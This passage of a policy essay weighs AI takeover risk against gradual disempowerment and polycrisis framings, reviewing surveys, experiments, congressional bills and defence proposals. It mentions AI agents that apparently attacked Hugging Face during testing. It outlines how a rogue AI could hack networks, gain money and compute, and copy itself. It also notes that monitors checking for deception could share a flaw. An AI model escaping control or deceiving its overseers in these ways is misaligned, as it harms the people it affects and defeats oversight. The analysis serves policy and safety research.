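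The argument about well-advised leaders is more serious. One of the paper's authors answered a similar point in a comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, saying that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, they might still fail to solve problems that need cooperation. Countries in an arms race could send AI diplomats to negotiate, but the diplomats might compete to make binding threats first, or fear that a complicated deal would weaken their side later. The author was uncertain and thought the outcome depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent. Researchers could begin to study this question with existing AI agents.

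Jedlička's objection to gradual scenarios, that people would fight back, applies here too. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier workers were. He also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government controls technology more tightly than either.

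Kulveit and colleagues could reply that variety will not last if countries that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. Jedlička's point is strongest if slower countries can stay prosperous and secure, perhaps by trading with faster ones or agreeing on common rules. It is weaker if those countries face military rivals that have automated everything.

There is some early evidence about how individuals give up control to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found patterns in which using AI could undermine their autonomy. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If the AI's influence stopped these teams' work from reflecting human values, but the teams were still more efficient, important work could drift away from what people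 want even with humans nominally doing it. This is a plausible first step towards gradual disempowerment, but conversations with a chatbot can't show whether a whole society would give up control in the same way.

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", included in Jason Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026), suggests one reason it might be hard to reverse course. When machines do the routine work and leave only emergencies to people, people get less of the practice they need to handle those emergencies.

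Polycrisis would probably make gradual disempowerment harder to stop. Davidson is optimistic partly because he thinks people can wait and respond to the problem as it emerges, since it would develop slowly and they would understand it better with time. This is a good argument if a society has functioning institutions, trusted information and attention to spare, but the four kinds of damage Bales describes would take these away. Davidson also expects the leading powers to cooperate because they will deal with one another repeatedly and have much to lose, but governments that fear imminent war or collapse may care less about future dealings.

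One way of losing control could also lead to the other. A government overwhelmed by crises might hand control of its budget, police and power grid to AI systems that manage them well, and people might welcome the help. Davidson thinks this could be a great improvement on human government if the systems were aligned. But misaligned systems would already have most of what they needed to take over.

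## Does attention to one danger reduce attention to the other?

New crises do not usually seem to make the public worry much less about old ones, though people may talk about the old ones less. There is much less evidence on whether new crises reduce the research, funding and political time given to old ones, which matter more to the dilution objection.

Someone can worry about disinformation and extinction at once, but a researcher who spends a year on disinformation can't spend that year on misalignment. Funders have to choose between projects unless they find more money, and a parliament has time to pass only a limited number of laws. So even if there is evidence that people's worries don't compete, we can't infer much from it about whether the two dangers compete for research time, funding or legislative time.

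### The distraction argument

Critics of existential-risk research raise the reverse of the dilution objection, arguing that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes this argument in response to the 2023 public statement on extinction from AI.

Richards and three other AI researchers think extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible but extremely unlikely. They compare it to an asteroid strike, on which the world spends relatively little because it is improbable. They also expect plenty of warning, because an AI would need a fully automated economy before it could do without people. Governments can pass only so many laws each year, academics have limited time, and funders have to set priorities. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention,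 so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing.

They add that rules written with superintelligence in mind might work poorly for other problems. For example, restricting the open release of AI models could help prevent an uncontrollable AI, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

Richards and colleagues claim that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms, but not the reverse. They think research on present problems such as manipulation by AI would also make a later catastrophe less likely. Some of it probably would, but if attention is finite, time spent on biased hiring software leaves less for testing models for deception. Their claim holds only if work on present harms protects people from takeover about as well as work aimed at it, or if takeover is so improbable that the difference hardly matters.

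They also worry that the prospect of extinction from AI will distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises, which are roughly the crises that make up the polycrisis. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* similarly argues that Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, makes such a good story that people may worry too much about it and too little about the climate. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further and calls talk of existential risk an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism, in which companies profit from people's personal data. On this view, people come to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

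Others reply that attention to one danger need not reduce attention to the other. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment that draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did create hype, it would not necessarily distract people from present harms. But the paper accepts that some distraction is possible when people discuss only imaginary future systems and explicitly play down current harms. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that one worry about AI usually goes along with others instead of replacing them.

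### Testing the distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third with 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic danger. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that style would not vary between groups.

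People then rated different outcomes of AI. "Capability" was how likely they thought AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was the chance of the outcome within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk on these ratings. The lower the number in the last column, the less easily chance could explain the result. These numbers are adjusted because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would probably have looked significant by luck.

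| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
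| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, their ratings of immediate harm should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. That fall, in the second study, was the largest change in the table and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so it is some evidence of distraction. But the third study, which was larger, showed a small rise that could easily be due to chance. The paper's title therefore overstates the result a little. The conclusion in the text, that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, is more accurate.

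People in the third study thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They also thought the two kinds of harm would have about the same impact if they happened, a view Parfit would have strongly disagreed with. Most of the public may not consider extinction uniquely bad, whatever order the news presents dangers in.

The experiments have limits. People rated each harm separately, so they could give every harm a high rating. Two of the studies also asked people to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but the article concentrates on the separate ratings. Asking about immediate harms also reminded everyone of them, and someone who rates bias as serious when a survey mentions it might otherwise never think about it. Finally, the experiments tested the effect of reading five headlines once, which may be very different from the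 effect of years of news coverage.

The third study partly repeated the first two, but no other researchers appear to have replicated the experiments. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise, regulation and institutional agendas.

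### Public concern about AI

Surveys suggest that many Americans worry about both kinds of harm. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five random-sample surveys, and all found more negative than positive views of AI. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

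Roser also cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 38% of people were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures are evidence against the idea that attention to jobs, misinformation and other everyday harms has stopped people worrying about extinction. But the question covered only extinction, so the 73% who were concerned may still care more about rent or healthcare.

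Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure for AI rules because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and cannot relate extinction to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that concern rises more with messages about job loss, damaged relationships or mental health.

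If they are right, campaigners might win more support for regulating AI by talking about everyday harms than by talking about takeover. That would count against the dilution objection, provided the support carried over to measures against misalignment. It might not carry over, because a voter who wants to protect children from chatbots may have no opinion on how companies should test a model for deception.

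### Does the polycrisis framing lower concern about extinction?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether presenting AI as one crisis among many makes people less concerned about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi come closest, because one of their groups read headlines only about immediate harms. Comparing that group's ratings of existential risk with the control group's would show whether reading about immediate harms reduces concern about extinction. The article includes a chart of these ratings but no statistical test of the difference. The data are public, so someone else could run one. Even that test would not measure the effect of a polycrisis framing, because the headlines were not about how the harms interact.

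The 2023 statement on extinction mentions AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Many people will therefore call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority even when it is listed with other dangers. But neither survey gave some respondents a version that left out pandemics and nuclear war, so the results cannot show whether mentioning them raised or lowered support.

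A simple experiment could test this directly. One group would read a text about misaligned AI on its own, and another would read the same text as part of an article on how AI, war, climate change and financial trouble make one another worse. Both groups would then rate their concern about extinction. They would also divide a fixed sum of money between alignment research and other causes, so that giving more to one would leave less for the other.

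### What happened to climate concern during Covid-19

The closest evidence comes from research on the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis. To explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people can worry only so much, so a new worry displaces an old one. After the 2008 recession, for example, researchers found that economic fears had displaced some concern about climate change.

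Covid-19 was a much harder test, and concern about climate change mostly held steady. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020. Of their four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly and the fourth fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose Covid-19.

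People did talk about climate change less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* reports the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid-19 and worried about it more, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about it did not. The paper tested two hypotheses, a finite pool of worry and a finite pool of attention, and these results fit only the second.

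Other studies mostly agree that a new crisis does not make people worry less about climate change. Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2022), in *The politics of intersecting crises*, found that Canadians in places with more Covid-19 did not come to consider climate change less important. Their sample was too small to detect a change of less than about a fifth of a standard deviation, so they could have missed a slight effect. Rinscheid and Koos, in *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures*, found in a 2022 experiment with 5,438 people that the economic effects of the war in Ukraine did not make participants less willing to support such measures.

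There are exceptions. In an experiment reported by Nature World News (2024), reminders of Covid-19 or the war in Ukraine noticeably lowered support for a fuel tax. But a fuel tax costs people money, so the reminders may have made them feel poorer rather than less worried about the climate. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* refers to research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts, but describes the evidence for the finite pool of worry as mixed.

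### Linking dangers and ranking them

In the Covid-19 studies, a real emergency shifted people's attention. The dilution objection is mainly about how writers present a danger, so experiments on presentation are more relevant. They suggest that connecting a danger to other problems does little harm, but telling people that it can wait does some harm.

Bergquist and colleagues gave some people a text explaining that Covid-19 and climate change both grow exponentially and that early action works best against both. The results of the four surveys were inconsistent, but together they showed a small rise in worry about climate change (0.085 standard deviations). Miniard and Attari (2025), in *Connecting climate change to important issues*, gave 2,165 people either no text or one connecting climate change to immigration, inflation or racial justice. Those who read a text were more likely to agree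 that climate change makes existing problems worse, but they did not become better at thinking about systems. The immigration text increased support for resettling climate refugees, but none of the texts increased support for any other policy.

*Using the COVID-19 economic crisis to frame climate change* (Ecker, Butler and colleagues, 2020) compared the effects of two opinion articles on support for climate action. One article, which presented the response to Covid-19 as a trial run for dealing with climate change, had no detectable effect. The other, which argued that climate change would have to take a "back seat" to economic recovery, lowered support in both experiments, which had 560 and 803 participants. The effect was small, explaining about 1% of the variation in support after adjusting for participants' politics and earlier beliefs. Without those adjustments, it was not statistically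 significant in the second experiment, and an earlier version of the study found no effect.

Most polycrisis research on AI resembles the texts that make connections. The Cascade Institute's list of 14 stresses describes how AI affects other systems, without suggesting that extinction can wait. The Brookings article on existential risk is closer to the back-seat argument, because it recommends that researchers spend most of their time on more urgent harms. If AI is like climate change in this respect, the dilution objection applies better to the Brookings article than to the Cascade Institute's list, at least for public opinion.

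AI may not be like climate change, though. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, since attitudes become more stable as a subject becomes familiar. The idea of extinction from AI is much newer to most people, so concern about it could be as easy to displace as concern about climate change was in 2008. Floods and heatwaves also keep reminding people of climate change, but people would have few such reminders of misaligned AI without more incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

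### Research

Covid-19 seems to have diverted some researchers' time from other dangers. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) collected 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and sorted them by topic. In 2020 the number of new documents on pandemics rose, while the number on every other topic fell or stayed the same. Scientific publishing as a whole did not dip that year. Jehn and colleagues think researchers who had been studying other dangers may have switched to pandemics. This possible shift is the clearest case of crowding out in the evidence reviewed here.

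Over a longer period, the field grew enough for one topic to gain without another losing, from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI has the most documents, with climate change a close second, and the topics' shares stayed fairly similar as the field expanded. Research on food security and global resilience became a topic of its own in 2015 without obvious loss to AI research. The worst-case literature therefore gives little sign that interest in other dangers has diluted interest in AI, or that AI has stopped researchers from studying other dangers, although nuclear war does not form a topic of its own.

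These counts leave out a lot of relevant work. A technical paper on detecting deception in AI models or a paper on biased algorithms may never use the phrase "existential risk". The counts therefore cannot show whether alignment researchers are moving to social harms, as the dilution objection predicts for a polycrisis made up of AI's own harms. Research on the two subjects also overlaps. Jehn and colleagues found that a substantial minority of the documents in their AI group discuss near-term risks.

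Experts on AI don't all focus on one danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8%, the centralisation of power by 23.5% and disinformation by 22.1%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got about 12.5%. The question covers only five years, so it would miss concerns about a takeover in the 2030s.

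### Funding and political time

None of these experiments and surveys measured budgets, so they cannot show whether either framing reduces funding for the other. Total spending on AI safety would not show this either, because the effect depends on what donors would otherwise have done. Suppose a foundation spends £10 million a year on misalignment and decides to put £3 million into studying how crises interact. Work on misalignment loses 30% of its money if the foundation's budget stays at £10 million, but loses nothing if a new donor who cares about polycrisis provides the £3 million.

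Either answer is plausible. A billionaire who gives money because they fear extinction might not otherwise have funded work on biased algorithms. Misalignment and AI's social harms seem more likely to compete for attention than AI and climate change do, because the same funders and researchers often deal with both kinds of AI harm. A good test would follow funders for several years and compare those that started polycrisis programmes with similar ones that did not.

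Extinction from AI clearly gained political attention in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* recalls that the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit that November. Critics, including the editors of *Nature*, thought it was getting too much attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. But a rise in attention to extinction does not show that attention to other harms fell. Showing that would require counting the hearings, laws and officials devoted to each over several years.

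Politicians can also deal with several dangers in one law. When Bergquist and colleagues asked Americans and Canadians to choose between Covid-19 recovery plans, adding popular climate measures to a plan raised support for it by 12 points out of 100 in the United States and 14 in Canada. AI safety rules might similarly pass more easily as part of a broader package. But negotiators still have limited time, and they could drop the rules on misalignment to get the rest through.

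## Where do the two framings recommend different policies?

People who fear an abrupt AI takeover mostly want governments to control the few organisations that could build a dangerous system, while people who fear entangled crises want many institutions to watch for damage and repair it. A government can do both, though some measures against one danger could make the other worse.

### Central control and distributed monitoring

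Kasirzadeh recommends a different kind of oversight for each of her two pathways. For the decisive pathway, she wants central control like the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. The response would have to be fast because a superintelligence could do its damage quickly.

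For the accumulative pathway, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Suppose a flaw in a popular AI model causes two incidents a month in each of ten sectors, and each sector's regulator investigates only if it sees five a month. No regulator would investigate, even though the flaw causes 20 incidents a month in total. A shared record would make the pattern much easier to see.

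Kasirzadeh would combine the two in a tiered scheme, with distributed monitoring of sectors and central oversight of advanced AI. Both tiers would be hard to carry out because the risks are difficult to measure. Inspectors can't determine a model's goals from its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, the way they can weigh enriched uranium, and a thief could copy those weights. Sector regulators would have to judge when many small harms were approaching a dangerous total. To the objection that this is too complicated to track, Kasirzadeh replies that a model of risk should be complicated if the world is. That is a good reason to attempt the monitoring, though it doesn't solve these measurement problems.

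She also wants safety researchers to give equal attention to how a superintelligence could fail and how social harms compound. Creating new monitoring bodies need not reduce the amount of alignment research, but dividing researchers' attention equally might, unless the number of researchers grows.

Bales tentatively suggests two ways to prevent a polycrisis caused by AI. One is to limit the concentration of power, which plays a major part in the routes to catastrophe he describes. The other is to protect society's capacity to think carefully about its problems and cooperate in solving them. The first fits awkwardly with central control, because a body that could stop any AI project in the world would itself be very powerful.

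### Halting the development of superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

For people worried about takeover, a ban on building advanced AI is the most direct measure, because a system that nobody builds can't take over. Their main doubt is about enforcement. If only careful developers obeyed the ban, careless ones would take the lead.

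A polycrisis analyst would expect less from a halt. Weaker AI can still replace workers, spread disinformation and help governments watch their citizens, so most of the harms in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario could continue. A sudden halt could even cause a crisis, because companies have built data centres in the expectation of more capable AI, and a ban might prompt investors to revalue them. Giving several years' notice would soften the shock, but it would also encourage developers to finish before the deadline. But a ban that countries trusted might calm the arms race that worries both sides.

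The statement belongs only partly to the existential-risk framing. It lists economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties among its concerns, as well as extinction, and its requirement of public support resembles Cremer and Kemp's demand for democratic control. It has not yet led to a law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but that senators said none of the AI bills before them was advancing.

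### Blocking dangerous models

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
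|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |
| Limits on the pace of development | The regulator could impose them | None | None |

The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, who sponsors the SAFE AI Act with two others, called the plan bipartisan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), though only one of the three sponsors is a Republican.

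The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what people worried about takeover want. It would let the regulator require meaningful human oversight and limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues point out that the regulator could use these powers to ban, in effect, fully automated AI research.

Evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so a rule that covered only releases would have missed them. But the agents attacked during a test, so evaluators would also have to make sure models could not escape during testing.

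Delay is a serious weakness of the draft. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks agents can handle was doubling every seven months. If that continued, agents could handle tasks about six times as long by the time those measures started.

From a polycrisis perspective, approving models one at a time misses the danger that many organisations will share one model's undiscovered flaws. Strict licensing could make this worse by leaving customers fewer models to choose from. An analyst with this concern would want the regulator to track both how each model behaves and how many essential services rely on it.

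The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability is well suited to harms like the break-in at Hugging Face, where a victim can sue. It is a much weaker deterrent against extinction, because nobody could sue afterward.

The three proposals leave stronger state laws in place. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an earlier Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws while giving the federal government the power to block unsafe models. Keeping both state and federal laws fits Kasirzadeh's tiered scheme, since states could act on harms that the federal regulator neglected.

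### Hardening power grids, networks and public health

Someone who fears polycrisis would give high priority to a power grid that engineers can restart quickly, because it would help after many different triggers, such as a storm, a cyberattack or a failure in an AI system.

Better cyber defence could also make takeover harder. The Federation of American Scientists explains that a rogue AI could break into networks, manipulate information, acquire money and computing power, and copy itself onto poorly protected machines, all without needing an army of robots. Better defences would obstruct most of these actions, at least if the AI is not vastly better at hacking than the defenders.

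The federation compares a rapid loss of control to a computer worm and a pandemic, which also spread by copying and exploit weaknesses in existing systems. The NotPetya malware did more than $10 billion of damage, and Covid-19 cost the world economy more than $10 trillion. Fast patching would help against another such attack, and early detection of outbreaks would help against another pandemic. But neither the malware nor the virus could plan, and the federation warns that a true rogue AI might do far more harm.

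People focused on takeover would therefore rank the parts of this measure differently. They would value secure data centres, and also tight control of the laboratories that make DNA to order, because an AI might use these laboratories to obtain a pathogen. Flood barriers and larger grain reserves would matter much less to them.

### Limiting corporate power

Bales's first suggestion and Luke Kemp's argument about "agents of doom" both imply that governments should stop a few AI companies from gaining too much wealth and influence. People worried about misalignment have reasons both to support and to oppose this, because the result depends on how a government does it.

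Suppose three companies each have an independent 2% chance of building a dangerous system in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 6%. If a government split each company into three, and all nine successors were as capable and careless as the original companies, the chance would rise to about 17%. Competition might also make them more careless. But the successors might be unable to afford the computing power to train a leading model, in which case the split would reduce the danger.

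A government could instead leave the companies intact and take some decisions away from them. Outside evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and a public veto over the most dangerous projects would limit what executives can do on their own, without creating more developers. These measures suit both framings better than a break-up, though they would do little about the companies' wealth or their influence over politicians.

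### Three conflicts

Those who expect superintelligence soon would rather fund alignment research than resilience measures such as stronger power grids, because they doubt that such defences would stop a superintelligence. Polycrisis analysts can answer that good defences may still work for years, and that grids need protecting anyway. Much of the money for grids and hospitals would come from energy and health budgets that would never have been spent on alignment research. The conflict is therefore sharpest for donors who specialise in AI safety, and much milder for governments.

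**Central control.** A government that can block any model could favour companies run by its friends, or keep the most capable systems for its own police and army. Either would add to the concentration of power that Bales fears. Supporters of central control can answer that the power to stop a project is less dangerous than the power to use what it produces, and that without government control a few executives make the decisions. They could also propose courts, published reasons for decisions and inspectors from several countries as safeguards.

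Those safeguards matter even without a new law. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the Trump administration's existing approach to licensing official. If officials already exercise this power informally, a statute could limit it by stating when they may block a model and how a company can appeal. A statute with vague limits could entrench the power.

**Using AI quickly against other crises.** A government facing a food shortage or an epidemic might want AI agents to run supply chains or hospitals as soon as they seem good enough. Polycrisis analysts have some reason to support this, because unresolved crises do harm and can make a society easier to take over, as the earlier probability example showed. Those worried about misalignment reply that an emergency is a bad time to test a system's goals, and that people rarely take back a job once a machine is doing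 it.

Deploying AI too quickly can also defeat the purpose of using it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nothing was wrong with the tool's goals, and it seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

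A partial solution is to prefer narrow tools to general agents. A program that forecasts harvests can help with a food shortage without controlling any lorries, ports or bank accounts. This is harder when the benefit comes from autonomy, as in cyber defence, where an agent may have to respond faster than any person can. Defenders would have to give such agents access to the networks they protect, and a misaligned agent could exploit that access.

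### Resilience as a third position

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position that fits neither framing. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. They want to find out how such institutions can work faster without losing what makes them useful.

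Kapoor and colleagues have critics of AI in mind as well as its promoters. They think some of the industry's strongest opponents share its belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Other critics, in their view, treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to adapt to them. As an example, they cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

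They favour a broad set of defences against risk, in which alignment is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central, partly because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so controlling a few developers would not be enough. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had made a similar case. It observed that many existing policies try to change what AI systems can do or who can use them, and recommended that societies also improve their ability to adapt.

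Kapoor and colleagues emphasize resilience, which polycrisis researchers would welcome, but they don't base their argument on entangled crises, and they want some institutions to adopt AI faster.

The argument about slow institutions applies better to AI's benefits than to its dangers. A drug company has to wait for a regulator's approval, but attackers, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, don't wait for permission. Attackers do face some physical limits, such as the supply of chips and electricity, so the argument still has some force against the fastest takeover scenarios.

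The claim that resilience is the most neglected defence is also debatable, because governments have long spent heavily on public health and emergency services for reasons unrelated to AI. It is more plausible for measures designed with AI in mind, such as keeping staff who could run a hospital if its AI systems had to be switched off.

Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test it with long, open-ended tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers. This is evidence that AI cannot yet fully automate research. But agents that write code and run experiments could greatly speed up research before they could produce a good paper alone, so a government relying on this test might get its warning late.

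### A joint programme in *Converging Risks*

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, published in May 2026, tries to serve people with very different expectations of AI. The Future of Life Institute paid for it and helped organise the meetings behind it, which more than 300 people attended. The federation distinguishes three views of AI and explains which policies are most urgent under each.

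| View of AI | Whose actions matter | Most urgent policies |
|---|---|---|
| "Mirage": AI is overhyped | People who sell, buy and promote it | Careful purchasing, limits on unsuitable uses, better evidence |
| "Normal technology": AI is powerful but manageable | Institutions and people working with AI | Testing before high-stakes use, training, stronger institutions |
| "Autonomous power": AI may escape human control | Increasingly, AI systems themselves | Early warning of automated AI research, securing models, planning for failure |

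The federation concentrates on the last two, because it thinks the global risks are easiest to see from there. It uses a formula common in national security:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

This resembles Liu and colleagues' formula but uses consequence instead of exposure. The difference matters for the dispute about extinction because an analyst using this formula has to consider how bad each outcome would be. The federation also recognises that threat and vulnerability can merge. Weak oversight of a powerful AI is a vulnerability, but if the AI escapes control as a result, it becomes a threat.

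Its recommendations begin with government expertise, including more staff for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI, and a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. Five further measures build on this:

- testing AI systems and watching for dangerous capabilities
- securing models, controlling access to them and reporting incidents
- governing the use of AI in settings such as weapons and biological design
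- helping defenders more than attackers, partly by delaying wide access to capabilities that favour attack
- building resilience for when prevention fails

The federation adds that resilience should not become an excuse for neglecting preventable dangers, which partly answers the dilution objection. But a government with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on each measure, and the federation says the value of each measure depends on which view of AI is right.

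It describes the measures as layers of defence, each with gaps, so disaster happens only when the gaps line up. Suppose a dangerous system has a 10% chance of getting past each of three layers. If the layers fail independently, its chance of getting past all three is one in a thousand. If they share a flaw, so that a system that gets past one gets past them all, the chance is one in ten. The layers could easily share a flaw if the company's testers, its monitoring team and the government's inspectors all relied on the same AI model to check for deception. Both framings therefore give reasons to build layers that work in different ways.

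The federation also recommends that policymakers ask whether evidence for or against any proposal will arrive in time to change course. This question is close to the center of the disagreement, because evidence of slow harms can build up over years of incidents, while the decisive evidence of a fast takeover might arrive too late to use. Measuring the share of AI research that AI already does is valuable for this reason. A slow rise would give a government time to strengthen its institutions, while a jump would make the case for emergency limits much stronger.

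The organisation behind the Statement on Superintelligence funded the report, which studies how AI interacts with nuclear, biological and cyber risks. A ban on superintelligence is not among the report's five measures. The funding is a small piece of evidence about attention, since it shows that concern about extinction can bring money to work on interacting dangers. But nobody outside the organisation can tell whether the money would otherwise have gone to work on misalignment.

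### Which choices depend on the framing?

Some policy choices don't depend much on the framing. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders that it had signed with many other organisations (ARI 2026). Some of them, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, are known for their concern about extinction. Others, such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause, work on consumer protection and democracy. The signatories asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

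Reporting incidents, hiring technical experts and strengthening cyber defence make sense under either framing. Agreement could weaken once officials have to decide the details. For example, one group might want audits to look for deception, and another for harm to children.

Other choices depend heavily on what people expect from AI.

| Choice | The case is stronger if |
|---|---|
| Halt the development of superintelligence | Alignment will probably not succeed in time, and countries can verify a ban |
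| Put more new money into grids and public health than into alignment | AI will remain too weak for years to overcome good defences |
| Give one body control of advanced AI | A single system could do irreversible harm within days |
| Regulate AI's total effect on a sector, as well as each model | Many acceptable systems can add up to serious harm |
| Let AI agents run essential services in an emergency | People can supervise them and take the work back afterwards |

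People who share a framing can still disagree about these conditions. Someone who fears takeover but thinks a ban is unenforceable might prefer to spend on alignment and cyber defence. Someone who fears polycrisis might support a halt because institutions are already struggling to keep up with existing AI.
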